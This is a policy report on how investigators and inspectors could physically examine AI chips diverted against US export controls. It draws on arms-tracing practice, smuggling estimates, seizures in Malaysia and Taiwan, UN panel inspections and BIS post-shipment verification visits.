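# How inspectors could get physical access to diverted AI chips

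## Why diverted AI chips do not reach investigators the way weapons do

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence. The best known come from the American company Nvidia, whose H100 and newer B200 are usually installed in servers, often eight to a machine. Since 2022 the United States has required a license to export the most powerful chips. According to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, the United States has refused licenses for China by default, with some exceptions, but restricted chips still get there. A diverted chip is one that has moved to a place or user that an export rule or agreement does not allow. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs and enforces export controls, is responsible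 for finding diverted chips.

Nearly everything outsiders know about diverted chips comes from documents and interviews. They would learn more by examining the chips themselves, and they could get access in a few ways. Customs officers may seize a shipment, or an official or the seller may visit the buyer. A future AI agreement may give inspectors a right of entry. Chips also leave their racks for repair, resale and eventually scrap, and an employee may tell an outsider where the machines are. People who trace weapons have worked from physical evidence for much longer, so their method is the obvious one to borrow. But it depends on getting hold of the weapons, and diverted chips rarely reach investigators in the same way.

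### How investigators trace a weapon

Tracing means following one identified object back through its sales records to the point where it left lawful possession. Conflict Armament Research, a British organization founded in 2011, does this in war zones. Its *Field Work* describes how teams inspect weapons that state forces have recovered, that fighters have surrendered or hidden, or that insurgents still hold. They photograph each item, copy its marks, record the date and location, and ask whoever has it how they got it. A rifle usually has its own serial number, while a rocket or a box of cartridges has a lot number shared with the rest of its batch. The organization's director, James Bevan, said in HuffPost's *This British Company Has Tracked Half A Million Illegal Weapons Fuelling Conflicts* that investigators can identify most common weapons on the spot from their design and markings.

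The investigators then send a trace request to the maker, or to the government of the country where the maker operates, asking who first received the weapon from the maker. The request includes all the markings, photographs and background they have gathered, according to the investigator Damien Spleeters, whose briefing WTTL covered in *industry cooperation in arms supply tracing*. The investigators put the same question to the buyer named in the reply and continue down the chain, checking each answer against packing lists, bills of lading and cargo manifests. They are looking for the point of diversion, where the last authorized holder let the item go.

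Many traces stall. Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing* reports that the organization sent 3,087 trace requests between 2015 and 2019 and received 1,238 replies, a rate of 40 percent. In 30 percent of attempted traces, someone had destroyed or discarded the records, or the company or state that held them no longer existed.

A missile tube captured in Iraq is an example of a successful trace. During the battle of Ramadi, in the winter of 2015–16, Iraqi Federal Police took the tube of a Bulgarian anti-tank guided missile from Islamic State forces, and a field team documented it on 18 February 2016. The Bulgarian government confirmed that the tube had left the country on 12 December 2015, bound for the US Department of the Army through an American dealer, with a certificate naming the United States as the end user. The battle ended on 9 February, so the weapon reached Islamic State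 within 59 days of its lawful export. Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) describes the case and includes a photograph, published by a Syrian opposition group later in 2016, of the group's fighters handling a missile from the same lot (serial number 365; the Ramadi tube's was 286). Both probably came through the same supply line. The US government had not answered the trace request when the study came out, so nobody has documented what happened between the Army's purchase and the missiles' arrival in the Syrian war. The tube's markings and Bulgaria's reply were still enough to identify the last lawful owner on record and roughly when the diversion happened.

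The same study covers 1,832 weapons and 40,984 rounds of ammunition. The teams spent 111 days on inspections between July 2014 and November 2017, with 84 site visits in Iraq and 27 in Syria. The Iraqi Security Forces and two Kurdish forces, the Peshmerga in Iraq and the YPG in Syria, made this possible by taking the teams to front-line positions and letting them into captured stores and workshops. These forces were at war with the owner of the weapons, so they had good reason to help. The work depended on permission, and the Syrian fieldwork stopped after the Kurdistan Regional Government restricted border crossings in 2015.

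A large find can show that items were diverted together, which a single object cannot. In a cache south of Mosul, the team found 122 Chinese light machine guns of one type, with serial numbers in or close to sequence, and concluded that they had been diverted from a single intended user in one large diversion. Across the whole sample, 845 weapons fell into 240 such sets. If somebody could read the serial numbers on a rack of accelerators, neighboring numbers would likewise suggest that they came from one diverted order. Photographs posted online seldom help because their origin is hard to verify and they often leave out the external and internal marks that a trace requires, so Conflict Armament Research uses them only occasionally.

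### Why an accelerator stays where it is

All of this work began after fighting had separated the object from its owner. The UN's panels of experts, small groups that report to the Security Council on breaches of sanctions, likewise depend heavily on what others have seized. Weapons are dropped in retreats or buried in caches, and a fired rocket leaves behind a motor or a tube. An AI accelerator is useful only while it has power, cooling and a fast network, so it stays for years in a guarded building whose owner wants to keep it. Its output is a computation, so using it leaves no hardware outside the building.

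The data center is also often in the country that the exporter suspects. The Iraqi police had captured their enemy's weapons, but Chinese police have no comparable reason to enter a Chinese data center, since selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out. The American authorities have a reason to enter but no power to do so. They also have limited control over the chips before they get there, and a chip can be diverted each time it is sold. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, attributes smuggling to the fact that factories outside the United States make most of the chips, and that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user.

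Chips should be easier to trace than guns in one respect, because their sales records are more likely to have survived. Of the recovered weapons that Conflict Armament Research could date, 71 percent were more than 20 years old, which is longer than the main international instrument on tracing small arms requires states to keep export records. The accelerators in the known smuggling cases are only a few years old, and a small number of companies made them, so the records of first sale should still exist. A middleman further along may have kept no records, or may have been a shell company from the start, but an investigator with a genuine serial number would at least know where to begin. But investigators don't have the serial number, because the chip that carries it is in a building someone else controls.

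### How many chips are out of sight

Researchers cannot count the chips in those buildings, so they have to estimate. The research group Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. Its median for computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The estimated number of chips is lower, about 466,000, because many are B200s and other models more powerful than an H100. If the median is right, smuggled hardware made up about a third of China's AI computing power.

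The researchers estimated the figure in two ways, one based on diversion and the other on resale. For diversion, they collected allegations from 2024 and 2025 that chips had left the legitimate market, mostly from indictments and press investigations. These covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced the total to account for claims that may be false or inflated and chips that may never have arrived in China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. For resale, they multiplied a plausible number of vendors inside China (38 to 150 in 2024) by a plausible yearly volume for each (about 200 to 12,000 chips), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. They ran the calculations thousands of times with random values for the uncertain quantities (a Monte Carlo simulation), which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents for diversion and 700,000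 for resale. The published estimate averages the two, with more weight on diversion. It is still closer to the resale figure because averaging two skewed distributions raises the median.

The least certain input is the share of diversion that prosecutors and reporters have uncovered. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 percent of smuggling is hidden. Estimates from the think tank CNAS for 2024 and the newsletter ChinaTalk for the period through 2025 have ranges that overlap with Epoch AI's. This overlap would be stronger support if the estimates were independent, but ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modeled its resale side on the CNAS method.

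The estimate is based on indictments, journalism and what reporters learned about the market, including photographs of smuggled chips in China, rather than on an examination of the chips themselves. The closest evidence to a physical inspection comes from the cloud company Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips across the company's sites, and the remaining 50,000 is inferred by subtraction. The model's estimate of diverted chips ranges from zero to 50,000 for Megaspeed, and for the servers in the Super Micro indictment it ranges from half to all of a $2.5 billion total. Someone who could count and identify the machines in the right buildings would narrow both ranges.

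### What documents can settle

Records can reveal a fair amount about diverted chips. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026) published an investigation based on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The investigation mapped the ownership of Megaspeed as well. Fifty-six chips is a very small number compared with Epoch AI's 466,000, but C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips named in the available documents.

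In one contract, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, ordered four A100s, an older Nvidia accelerator, from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. The institute said the chips were for a communications management platform. According to C4ADS, buyers often include the restricted chips in large orders for many products, where American regulators are unlikely to spot them, and regional resellers with no license to sell Nvidia products often handle the deal. Other entries are less complete. Shanghai Maritime University's two A800s and ten RTX 4090s come from a tender that it had not yet awarded, and the entry for Minzu University lists a facial recognition server but no chip model.

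Even the firmest of these documents leaves open whether the chip was exported illegally. American rules have barred the A100 from China since October 2022, but Nvidia could sell it there freely before then. Four A100s that change hands in 2025 may have been smuggled in after the ban, or they may have sat in a Chinese warehouse since 2021. Investigators can't tell which from the contract, though they could from a serial number, because Nvidia would know when and to whom it sold that unit. The contract also doesn't show whether the seller delivered, whether the goods matched the description or where they are now. C4ADS therefore writes only that chips "likely" reach Chinese end users by the routes it found.

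Other kinds of indirect evidence have similar limits. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reported in November on procurement records for a purchase the month before. The records identify the buyer and the chip model, but not the individual chips. At Epoch AI, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compared customs statistics and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The discrepancy is large enough to take seriously, but customs totals do not identify individual accelerators.

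Some evidence comes from AI models themselves. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, examined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of systems released by Chinese companies. It found numerical patterns matching Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. For two of them, it reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips. This is strong evidence about the type of chip that created the weights, but the paper treats the further claim that the models were also trained on Blackwell as supported but unproven. The patterns also don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers are generally allowed to rent computing power in data centers abroad, so a Blackwell pattern is equally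 consistent with a smuggled server in China and a lawful one in another country.

### Three levels of access

How much an examiner can learn from the hardware depends on how much access the person in charge of the building allows. The weakest form of hands-on access is a visual check, where the examiner looks at the equipment and reads its labels. This can establish that servers of a certain description were in a certain room on a certain day, and it may yield serial numbers for the manufacturer to look up. A visual check is often enough for a rifle, because the factory puts the serial number on the weapon. Even so, Conflict Armament Research has found marks that someone had ground off or painted over, and it puts counterfeits at about two percent of the weapons it traces. Deception is easier with a server, because the accelerators are inside the case while the label is on the outside, and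 someone can move the label to another case in a minute.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes remote video inspection as cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, for example with a synthetic video feed. Tavenner reports that Feldgoise and colleagues found that physical inspection met their criteria, but judged that video inspections and inspections in which the owner mails in the hardware were not secure enough.

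In a powered check, someone switches the equipment on and reads the chip's identity electronically. This ties the identification to the processor rather than to a sticker, and it exposes an empty case or a dummy. It requires more of the host, who has to supply electricity, interrupt whatever the machine was doing, and let the examiner connect to it or run a program on it. The reading also passes through the host's computer, so the host could in principle alter it on the way. The result is more reliable if the examiner brings the reading equipment and watches the cables than if they copy numbers off a screen.

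Custody is the strongest form of access. An examiner who keeps the chip can open and test it, compare it with a genuine part, look for altered identifiers and repeat the work if the owner disputes the result. To convince others, the examiner also needs a chain of custody, a record of who held the chip from its discovery to its examination, which shows that nobody swapped or altered it. Few owners will agree to give up custody, because it takes a valuable machine out of service and may incriminate them. In practice the examiner has to wait for a seizure, buy the chip or get it from someone who already has it. Even then, the examiner learns only the chip's identity and where it was found. To find out how it got there, the examiner has to ask the maker who bought that unit, as weapons tracers do, and then ask the buyer where it went.

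## Seizures at borders and in criminal cases

Seizure is the most direct way for a state to get custody of a chip because it doesn't require the owner's consent. Between December 2025 and October 2026, authorities in the United States, Taiwan and Malaysia announced that they had seized AI hardware worth tens of millions of dollars from suspected smugglers. The needs of the criminal case determine how closely officers then examine the hardware, and outsiders learn only what the officers' government decides to share.

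### From suspicion to an opened crate

Customs officers can open only a small part of the cargo at a large airport, so they need a reason to inspect a particular shipment, such as a tip or an oddity in the paperwork. In September 2025 Malaysian officers inspected a container at Port Klang because the Saudi narcotics authority had sent them information, according to Bernama's *Drug Smuggling Attempts Worth RM6.65 Mln Foiled* (2025). Paperwork may stand out because the description is vague or doesn't fit the weight. For example, a server with eight accelerators weighs more than 100 kilograms, which is heavy for a shipment declared as a component.

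Both large Malaysian seizures took place in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport, where goods can wait for an onward flight without formally entering the country. On 5 June 2026, officers found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. The shipper had declared them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit stop, according to the airport's customs director, whom The Straits Times (2026) cited in *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. On 15 October, officers inspected a warehouse in the zone and found another 30 servers, declared as electronic components. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the October shipment had arrived under a single air waybill, the document that identifies an air shipment and names its sender and recipient.

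Each shipment had come from one Asian country and was about to leave for another, but customs identified neither country. The June announcement also left out the maker of the chips (The Next Web, 2026). In October a new director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, declined to discuss the origin or final destination while the investigation was under way (Associated Press, in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of AI chips*, 2026).

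Customs did not explain what had led officers to either shipment. Aspalila suspected that the same syndicate was behind both and linked it to at least five cases, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). What officers learned in June may therefore have helped them in October. Luck probably also plays a part, because officers looking for drugs have reason to open computer equipment too. Five days after the June seizure, officers in the same zone opened six boxes of computer casings and found 4,760 vape cartridges that they believed contained methamphetamine, according to The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026).

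After opening a crate, officers have to identify what is inside, and the labels may be false. In Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation made public in December 2025, prosecutors alleged that workers in US warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels on accelerators with labels for an invented company, SANDKYAN (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). Officers can check mislabeled hardware by opening the case and reading the marks on the circuit boards, or by turning it on and testing it. But a server with eight recent accelerators can draw ten kilowatts or more at full load, so customs may have to move it to a better equipped building before turning it on. Malaysian customs showed reporters a pallet of the June servers but did not publish the chip model or explain how officers had identified it.

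### What the law lets a state keep

Malaysian officers can't seize goods under American export rules, so the seizure has to rest on Malaysian law. In July 2025 Malaysia began controlling the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance American AI chips under Section 12 of its Strategic Trade Act. Transshipment is the transfer of cargo from one carrier to another on its way through the country. Popular AI points out that the trade ministry's guideline also applies the controls in free zones, which is why officers could act at the airport. Malaysia has also notified the World Trade Organization of the licensing requirement in the entry *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

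Section 12 was poorly suited to this purpose because it covers goods that are not on Malaysia's control list only if they have a known or suspected link to a restricted activity. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that this means possible involvement in weapons of mass destruction. Another law firm's analysis, Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, concludes that a sender who neither knows nor has reason to suspect such a use need not give the required 30 days' notice, though the ministry might still insist on it. Officials have since interpreted the requirement more broadly. The ministry's updated guideline tells operators to submit an assessment form whenever the hardware meets the technical specifications or its classification is uncertain, and in June the airport's customs director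 said that anyone moving controlled AI chips must notify the ministry. If a defendant contests this interpretation, the outcome may depend on what the sender knew about the end use, which inspectors cannot determine by examining the chip.

The penalties are heavy enough to make prosecution worthwhile. An individual who knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM10 million, ten years in prison or both, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. To prove the offense, prosecutors mainly need the chip's model and performance, the shipping papers, and evidence that there was no permit and of what the sender knew. But they don't need to know who first bought the chip from Nvidia, so an officer could prepare a complete case without asking Nvidia about a serial number.

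Seized hardware is stored as evidence, and what happens to it there depends on the country's criminal procedure. Taiwanese courts have set out the rules in unrelated cases. According to the Taipei District Court, officers may seize anything that could serve as evidence or that a court could confiscate. They must return an item before the case ends if there is no reason to keep it. They must also return it if the judgment doesn't order confiscation, although they can hold it through an appeal where necessary.

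The authorities may also sell seized goods before any judgment and hold the money in their place, if the goods may lose value or are difficult or very expensive to store. The Keelung District Court quoted this rule in a dispute over a defendant's Maserati, which prosecutors had ordered sold because it was standing outdoors, unused and losing value. AI servers fit this rule well because newer models quickly push down the price of older ones. A sale preserves the owner's financial claim, but it puts a restricted machine back on the market, and nobody can open the server again to check a disputed reading.

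The people who lost the hardware may try to get it back sooner. In the Gatekeeper case, the government alleges that Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia company with a Chinese parent, directed discussions about a story to persuade federal authorities to release detained accelerators. Yuan also allegedly discussed giving the authorities false information about the final customer. If an agency has not identified the chips by the time it hears such a story, it has little to check the story against.

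### What the American and Taiwanese authorities held

The Justice Department did not publish a count of the chips seized in Gatekeeper. Its announcement lists more than $50 million in advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip to which most accelerators belong) in the heading, but more than $50 million in Nvidia technologies and cash in the text, so the chips alone may be worth less. At a rough price of $30,000 each, $50 million would buy about 1,700 accelerators. The larger figure in the announcement, $160 million, is the value of the H100 and H200 chips that the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025. Much of that hardware had already left the country. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty.

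Conditions for tracing were nearly ideal. The alleged scheme ran through warehouses inside the United States, where federal agents can search with a warrant, and the investigating agencies included the export enforcement office of BIS. Agents could also ask Nvidia about any serial number without going through a foreign government, but they have not published the results of any such inquiries.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged employees of Nvidia, the server maker Supermicro and several Taiwanese companies over the sale of 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) cites the prosecutors' statement that 74 servers reached Chinese buyers and the authorities seized the other 56. The seized servers all came from the last batch of 64, of which eight had already left through Japan and Hong Kong.

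Accounts of the seizure disagree. The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) reports that the 56 servers were seized at Taiwan's border, and Ho (2026), writing for the Taiwanese outlet SUN Media, credits customs officers who noticed irregularities. Reports from the time describe a police operation. On 20 May prosecutors sent a coast guard unit to search 12 locations, including homes and offices, where it seized 50 servers along with phones, computers and account books, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* (2026). A coast guard photograph from that day, published with Lin, Yang and Chung's *Tech execs held in China chip smuggling case*, shows servers in a warehouse in the port city of Keelung. The Taiwanese broadcaster SET News (2026) traced the case to a drug investigation. Customs may have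 stopped the other six servers separately, which would reconcile the accounts, but the published reports don't establish this.

Eight days after the search, Supermicro (2026) announced that it had worked with the Taiwanese authorities on the seizure of the 50 servers. It said it had sold them to an authorized reseller and that someone had then acquired them by deception. Identifying the original sale is the first step in tracing diverted servers, and Supermicro did it in about a week, though it did not explain how it had matched the machines to the sale. The indictment later made relying on the maker look riskier, because two of the defendants were sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch and another was a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office.

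### How many chips seizures catch

If each of the 102 Malaysian servers held the usual eight chips, the two seizures caught 816 chips, about 0.3 percent of the roughly 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved into China in 2025. This comparison is rough because the seizures happened in 2026, and the true share could be higher or lower depending on how smuggling has changed since 2025. Malaysia also hasn't confirmed that the servers were going to China.

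The assumption of eight chips per server is also doubtful, because the servers in the two shipments had very different values. Customs put the June servers at RM52.92 million including duties and taxes, or about RM735,000 each. The October servers came to RM49.5 million, or RM1.65 million each, more than twice as much. For comparison, Taiwanese prosecutors put the market value of the Supermicro servers at NT$10 million each, about $316,000, according to Taiwan News. The table converts the Malaysian figures at the October exchange rate.

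| Seizure | Servers held | Value per server | Chips, at eight per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, June 2026 | 72 | about $180,000 | 576 |
| Malaysia, October 2026 | 30 | about $400,000 | 240 |
| Taiwan, 2026 | 56 | about $316,000 | 448 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, announced December 2025 | not published | not published | about 1,700 if the whole $50 million was chips |

The June servers may have contained older or fewer accelerators, or somebody may have understated their price. If each of those 72 servers held four chips, the Malaysian total would fall to 528, or about 0.2 percent. The Taiwanese count is uncertain for a similar reason. Lin and colleagues identify the chips as GB300s, a version that Nvidia combines with its own central processor and usually supplies four to a unit. PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* cites a prosecutors' document that identifies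 them as B300s, and the prosecutors' document is the better source. Anyone with access to one server could settle the question in minutes.

Adding the Taiwanese servers brings the total to 1,264 chips, or 0.45 percent of Epoch AI's figure for 2025. Including Gatekeeper, on the most generous reading, raises the share to about 1 percent. The other Malaysian cases would hardly change it. Aspalila valued the five cases linked to the syndicate at more than RM100 million in total, and the two airport seizures account for RM102.4 million, so the other three were probably small. Governments may have made other seizures, announced or unannounced, but these would have to involve many times more hardware than the seizures counted here to bring the share to even 10 percent.

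Seized chips are also a skewed sample. Officers found the Malaysian servers under false descriptions, and checking cargo against its declaration can expose that kind of smuggling. The same check does not catch a smuggler who declares servers correctly but lies about the customer. The first 74 Taiwanese machines reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, before anyone stopped the scheme. Examining every seized chip would therefore reveal more about the smuggling routes that failed than about those that still work.

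### What a seized chip proves

A server in an airport warehouse comes with a waybill that names a sender and a recipient. In both Malaysian cases, customs called in a local company that had arranged the shipment. If the maker can also match the serial numbers to a sale, investigators know both ends of the route and can question the companies in between.

Inspectors have much less evidence of where a seized shipment would have gone next. The recipient on a waybill may be a freight agent or a shell company, and the next stop may only be another transfer point. Eight of the Taiwanese servers went to Japan, then to Hong Kong for delivery to Chinese buyers. An inspector who had opened one on arrival in Japan could have proved that the server was there and perhaps who had sent it, but might have found nothing in the crate that pointed to China.

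The chip also hasn't done any work for the final buyer. The Iraqi police took the missile tube in Ramadi from the fighters who had it, so where they found it was evidence of who had it. A new server in a crate is evidence only that somebody intended to deliver it. A used server might hold more evidence, because its built-in management computer can keep a log of starts and faults, but that log would record an earlier holder's use. Evidence about the intended user has to come from orders, payments and messages. The phones and account books seized in Taiwan on 20 May may therefore have been more useful for identifying that user than the 50 servers.

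### How UN experts got to see intercepted cargo

No outsider has a general right to enter a customs warehouse and examine the evidence, but the UN's panels of experts gained access often enough to be worth studying. The Security Council created the panel on North Korea in 2009 through Resolution 1874, which also required any state that inspected or seized suspect North Korean cargo to report the details promptly to the Council's sanctions committee. This gave the experts an official way to learn of seizures and inspection finds. But the Council only urged states to cooperate with the panel and gave it no power of search, so its members needed an invitation from the government holding the goods to see them.

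In July 2013, Panama stopped the North Korean freighter *Chong Chon Gang* near the canal on suspicion of carrying drugs and found military equipment under more than 200,000 bags of Cuban sugar. The government asked the United Nations for experts, and a UN panel visited in August. Its March 2014 report lists two dismantled MiG-21 fighters, 15 MiG-21 engines, parts of air defense missile systems and ammunition. The panel also studied the ship's papers, which included instructions to the crew on hiding the cargo and making a false declaration. Cuba said it had sent old weapons for repair and expected them back, but the panel concluded that the shipment violated UN sanctions on North Korea.

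Panama gave the experts both the cargo and the documents, and the documents helped them answer Cuba's explanation. Chip investigators would also need both. Someone who saw the Malaysian servers without the waybill could identify the model but not who had declared the servers as components.

In the panel's last well-known examination, in April 2024, three of its members traveled to Ukraine to inspect debris from a missile that had hit Kharkiv on 2 January. They identified it as a North Korean missile of the Hwasong-11 series. The Ukrainian authorities supplied a trajectory that pointed to Russian territory, but the panel members could not independently establish who had launched the missile or from where.

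The panel's mandate expired days later, on 30 April 2024, because Russia had vetoed its renewal on 28 March. The sanctions and the duty to report seizures stayed in force, but the committee no longer had a group of experts to send on inspections. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the reporting. Its members can contribute their own intelligence and publish without Russian or Chinese agreement, which the panel could not always do.

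But the new team has no Security Council mandate. A government reluctant to offend Russia or China could tell them that it was helping the United Nations when it invited the panel, but it cannot say this when it invites a group of American allies. The panel also included Russian and Chinese experts, so a finding signed by all its members was harder to dismiss as one side's accusation.

The team is the more likely model for chips. Chip export rules are national laws with no UN embargo behind them, and China could veto any Security Council resolution to create a panel that examines chips on their way to China. A group of willing states would not need a Council vote, but it would still need a country like Malaysia, which trades heavily with both the United States and China, to let inspectors into the warehouse.

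### Terms for sharing seized chips

Someone first has to tell the examiners that the chips exist. Malaysian customs announced its June seizure after 21 days and its October seizure after 13, which is reasonably quick, but the announcements contained nothing that a maker could look up. Hong Kong's customs service provides more detail in the notices it posts to owners of seized goods, who then have 30 days to contest forfeiture, the permanent loss of the goods to the state. Hong Kong Customs's *Notice* (2024) lists the models and quantities of a router and several controllers from an airport seizure, along with the date, the cargo terminal and the waybill numbers. Another Hong Kong notice, from November 2025, appeared four weeks after officers seized goods from an export container. The notices are meant to protect owners, but a similar form would suit accelerators, with the serial numbers in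 a confidential annex.

Speed matters because the rest of the order may still be in transit. If the maker learns within days which units are in the warehouse, it can look up what else the same customer bought and warn other ports. After six months it can still identify the first buyer, but the other units from the order will probably be running in a data center.

The chips must then stay where examiners can reach them. Under rules like Taiwan's, a prosecutor could lawfully sell the servers during the investigation, before any outside examiner had asked to see them. To preserve some access without storing every server for years, a state could switch on each one, record the identity of every accelerator, sell most of the servers to a vetted buyer and keep a few complete ones until the case and any outside examination are over. A later examiner could use those servers to test whether the original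 readings were sound, but couldn't recheck the ones already sold.

Who carries out the examination affects how far others will trust it. The maker has to take part, since it holds the sales records and knows what a genuine unit looks like. But it shouldn't work alone. In the Taiwanese indictment, the companies best placed to trace the servers employed some of the people accused of diverting them. The exporting government also has an interest in the result, and a buyer's government could claim that the Americans had invented the match. In a joint examination, the seizing state's officers would open the server, and the maker's technicians and an independent specialist would read the identifiers together, each keeping a copy. The maker could then search its records for all the serial numbers, with the specialist checking the entries.

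None of this helps if someone could have swapped the chips beforehand. One of the October servers was worth about $400,000, so a thief or a corrupt warehouse worker would have reason to swap its chips and close the case again. To keep an unbroken chain of custody, officers photograph the crate before anyone opens it, then put a numbered seal on each server and log everyone who handles it. They should also take an electronic reading of each chip as early as possible and repeat it at the joint examination, because matching readings show that nobody has swapped the chips in between. Waybills and phones from a chip seizure would need similar care, as the ship's papers did in the *Chong Chon Gang* case.

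### Why investigators keep quiet

Criminal investigators have good reasons to resist much of this. In the Taiwanese case, a first round of raids in May led to the detention of three men whom prosecutors suspected of exporting the servers. Investigators searched the offices of Supermicro, the distributor Albatron and a data center company only weeks later, and a court approved the detention of two Supermicro managers and an Albatron vice president. If the prosecutors had published the serial numbers in May, anyone who had handled the original order would have known that the servers could be traced to them and would have had time to destroy records.

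Notifying the maker confidentially carries the same danger when the suspects work there. Supermicro was cooperating with the authorities in May while two of its managers, who later became defendants, were still free. The company may have limited the inquiry to a few people at its American headquarters, but a state that seizes chips can't count on that. Sending the numbers to an enforcement agency in the exporting country would be safer, because the agency can ask the maker about a large set of units without revealing which of them officers have found.

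Authorities have less reason to keep details of the hardware secret. A smuggler whose 30 servers were seized from a warehouse already knows their model and number. Publishing the model would let outsiders check the count of chips and whether the hardware falls under the controls. The origin and destination are more sensitive, because investigators may be waiting for a second shipment on the same route or for help from a foreign police force. Malaysia may also have diplomatic reasons for withholding them, though customs cited only the investigation.

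A seizing state could release the information in stages, giving the serial numbers to a trusted agency within days, the model and quantity to the public within weeks, and the route once prosecutors file charges. In Taiwan, prosecutors filed charges about three months after the first search, and the indictment revealed the number of servers, the three batches and the countries they had passed through. Waiting for charges could delay release much longer elsewhere, because an investigation without a defendant can stay open for years. Malaysian authorities had detained one suspect when they announced the June seizure and had arrested nobody when they announced the October case. A fixed deadline, which the investigating state could extend if it gave reasons, would keep the information from being withheld indefinitely by default.

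## Visits by the exporting government and the seller

After a server reaches its buyer, customs officers can no longer inspect it, but the exporting government and the companies that made or sold it can still ask to see it. The American government does this through post-shipment verification, in which a BIS officer visits a buyer abroad to check whether exported goods are where they should be. Nvidia and the server makers carry out similar visits.

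A visit can reveal that chips are missing, but it rarely leads to them, because the officer goes to the address in the export papers and smuggled chips are somewhere else. If an invoice lists ten servers and the officer finds six, investigators know that four are gone and who was supposed to have them. A weapons trace works in the opposite direction, starting with a recovered weapon and looking for its lawful holder.

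### From a shipping record to a rating

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how these visits work. Specialists at BIS search shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for shipments, buyers or destinations that look risky. They notify an export control officer, who visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are accounted for and that the buyer is using them as intended. The procedure as described does not require the officer to open a machine or switch it on. The auditors consulted the June 2011 edition of the manual for these visits, which predates the first controls on AI chips by 11 years.

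The buyer normally knows about the visit in advance, because the officer needs someone to unlock the building and point out the goods. After the visit, the specialist gives the check one of three ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | Follow-up that BIS guidance requires |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer has the item and is complying with the license and the rules | None |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a breach, such as an item that has gone to another user or place | Add the buyer to a watch list and open an investigative lead |
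| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused entry or nobody could find the buyer | Add the buyer to a watch list |

An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry, which BIS's own special agents may take further. Once a buyer is on the watch list, BIS looks more closely at its name in later license applications. Specialists have ten days to send a favorable result to their supervisor and five days to send either of the other two results.

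The guidance requires a lead when the officer finds servers missing, but not when the officer never gets in, so a buyer who has already shipped the servers elsewhere may be better off keeping the officer out than allowing a count. BIS can still investigate an unverified buyer and has another way to punish a refusal, but it isn't required to do either.

### Who has to agree to a visit

A buyer's duty to admit an officer usually comes from the export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to a license and ask the buyer to accept them in writing before the goods leave. The strictest terms are for trusted buyers in the Validated End User program, who don't need individual licenses but must agree in advance to on-site reviews by American officials. In 2024, the BIS rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened this program to data centers in certain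 countries. When an export needs no license, the buyer has made no such promise to BIS and admits the officer because it wants to keep buying American goods.

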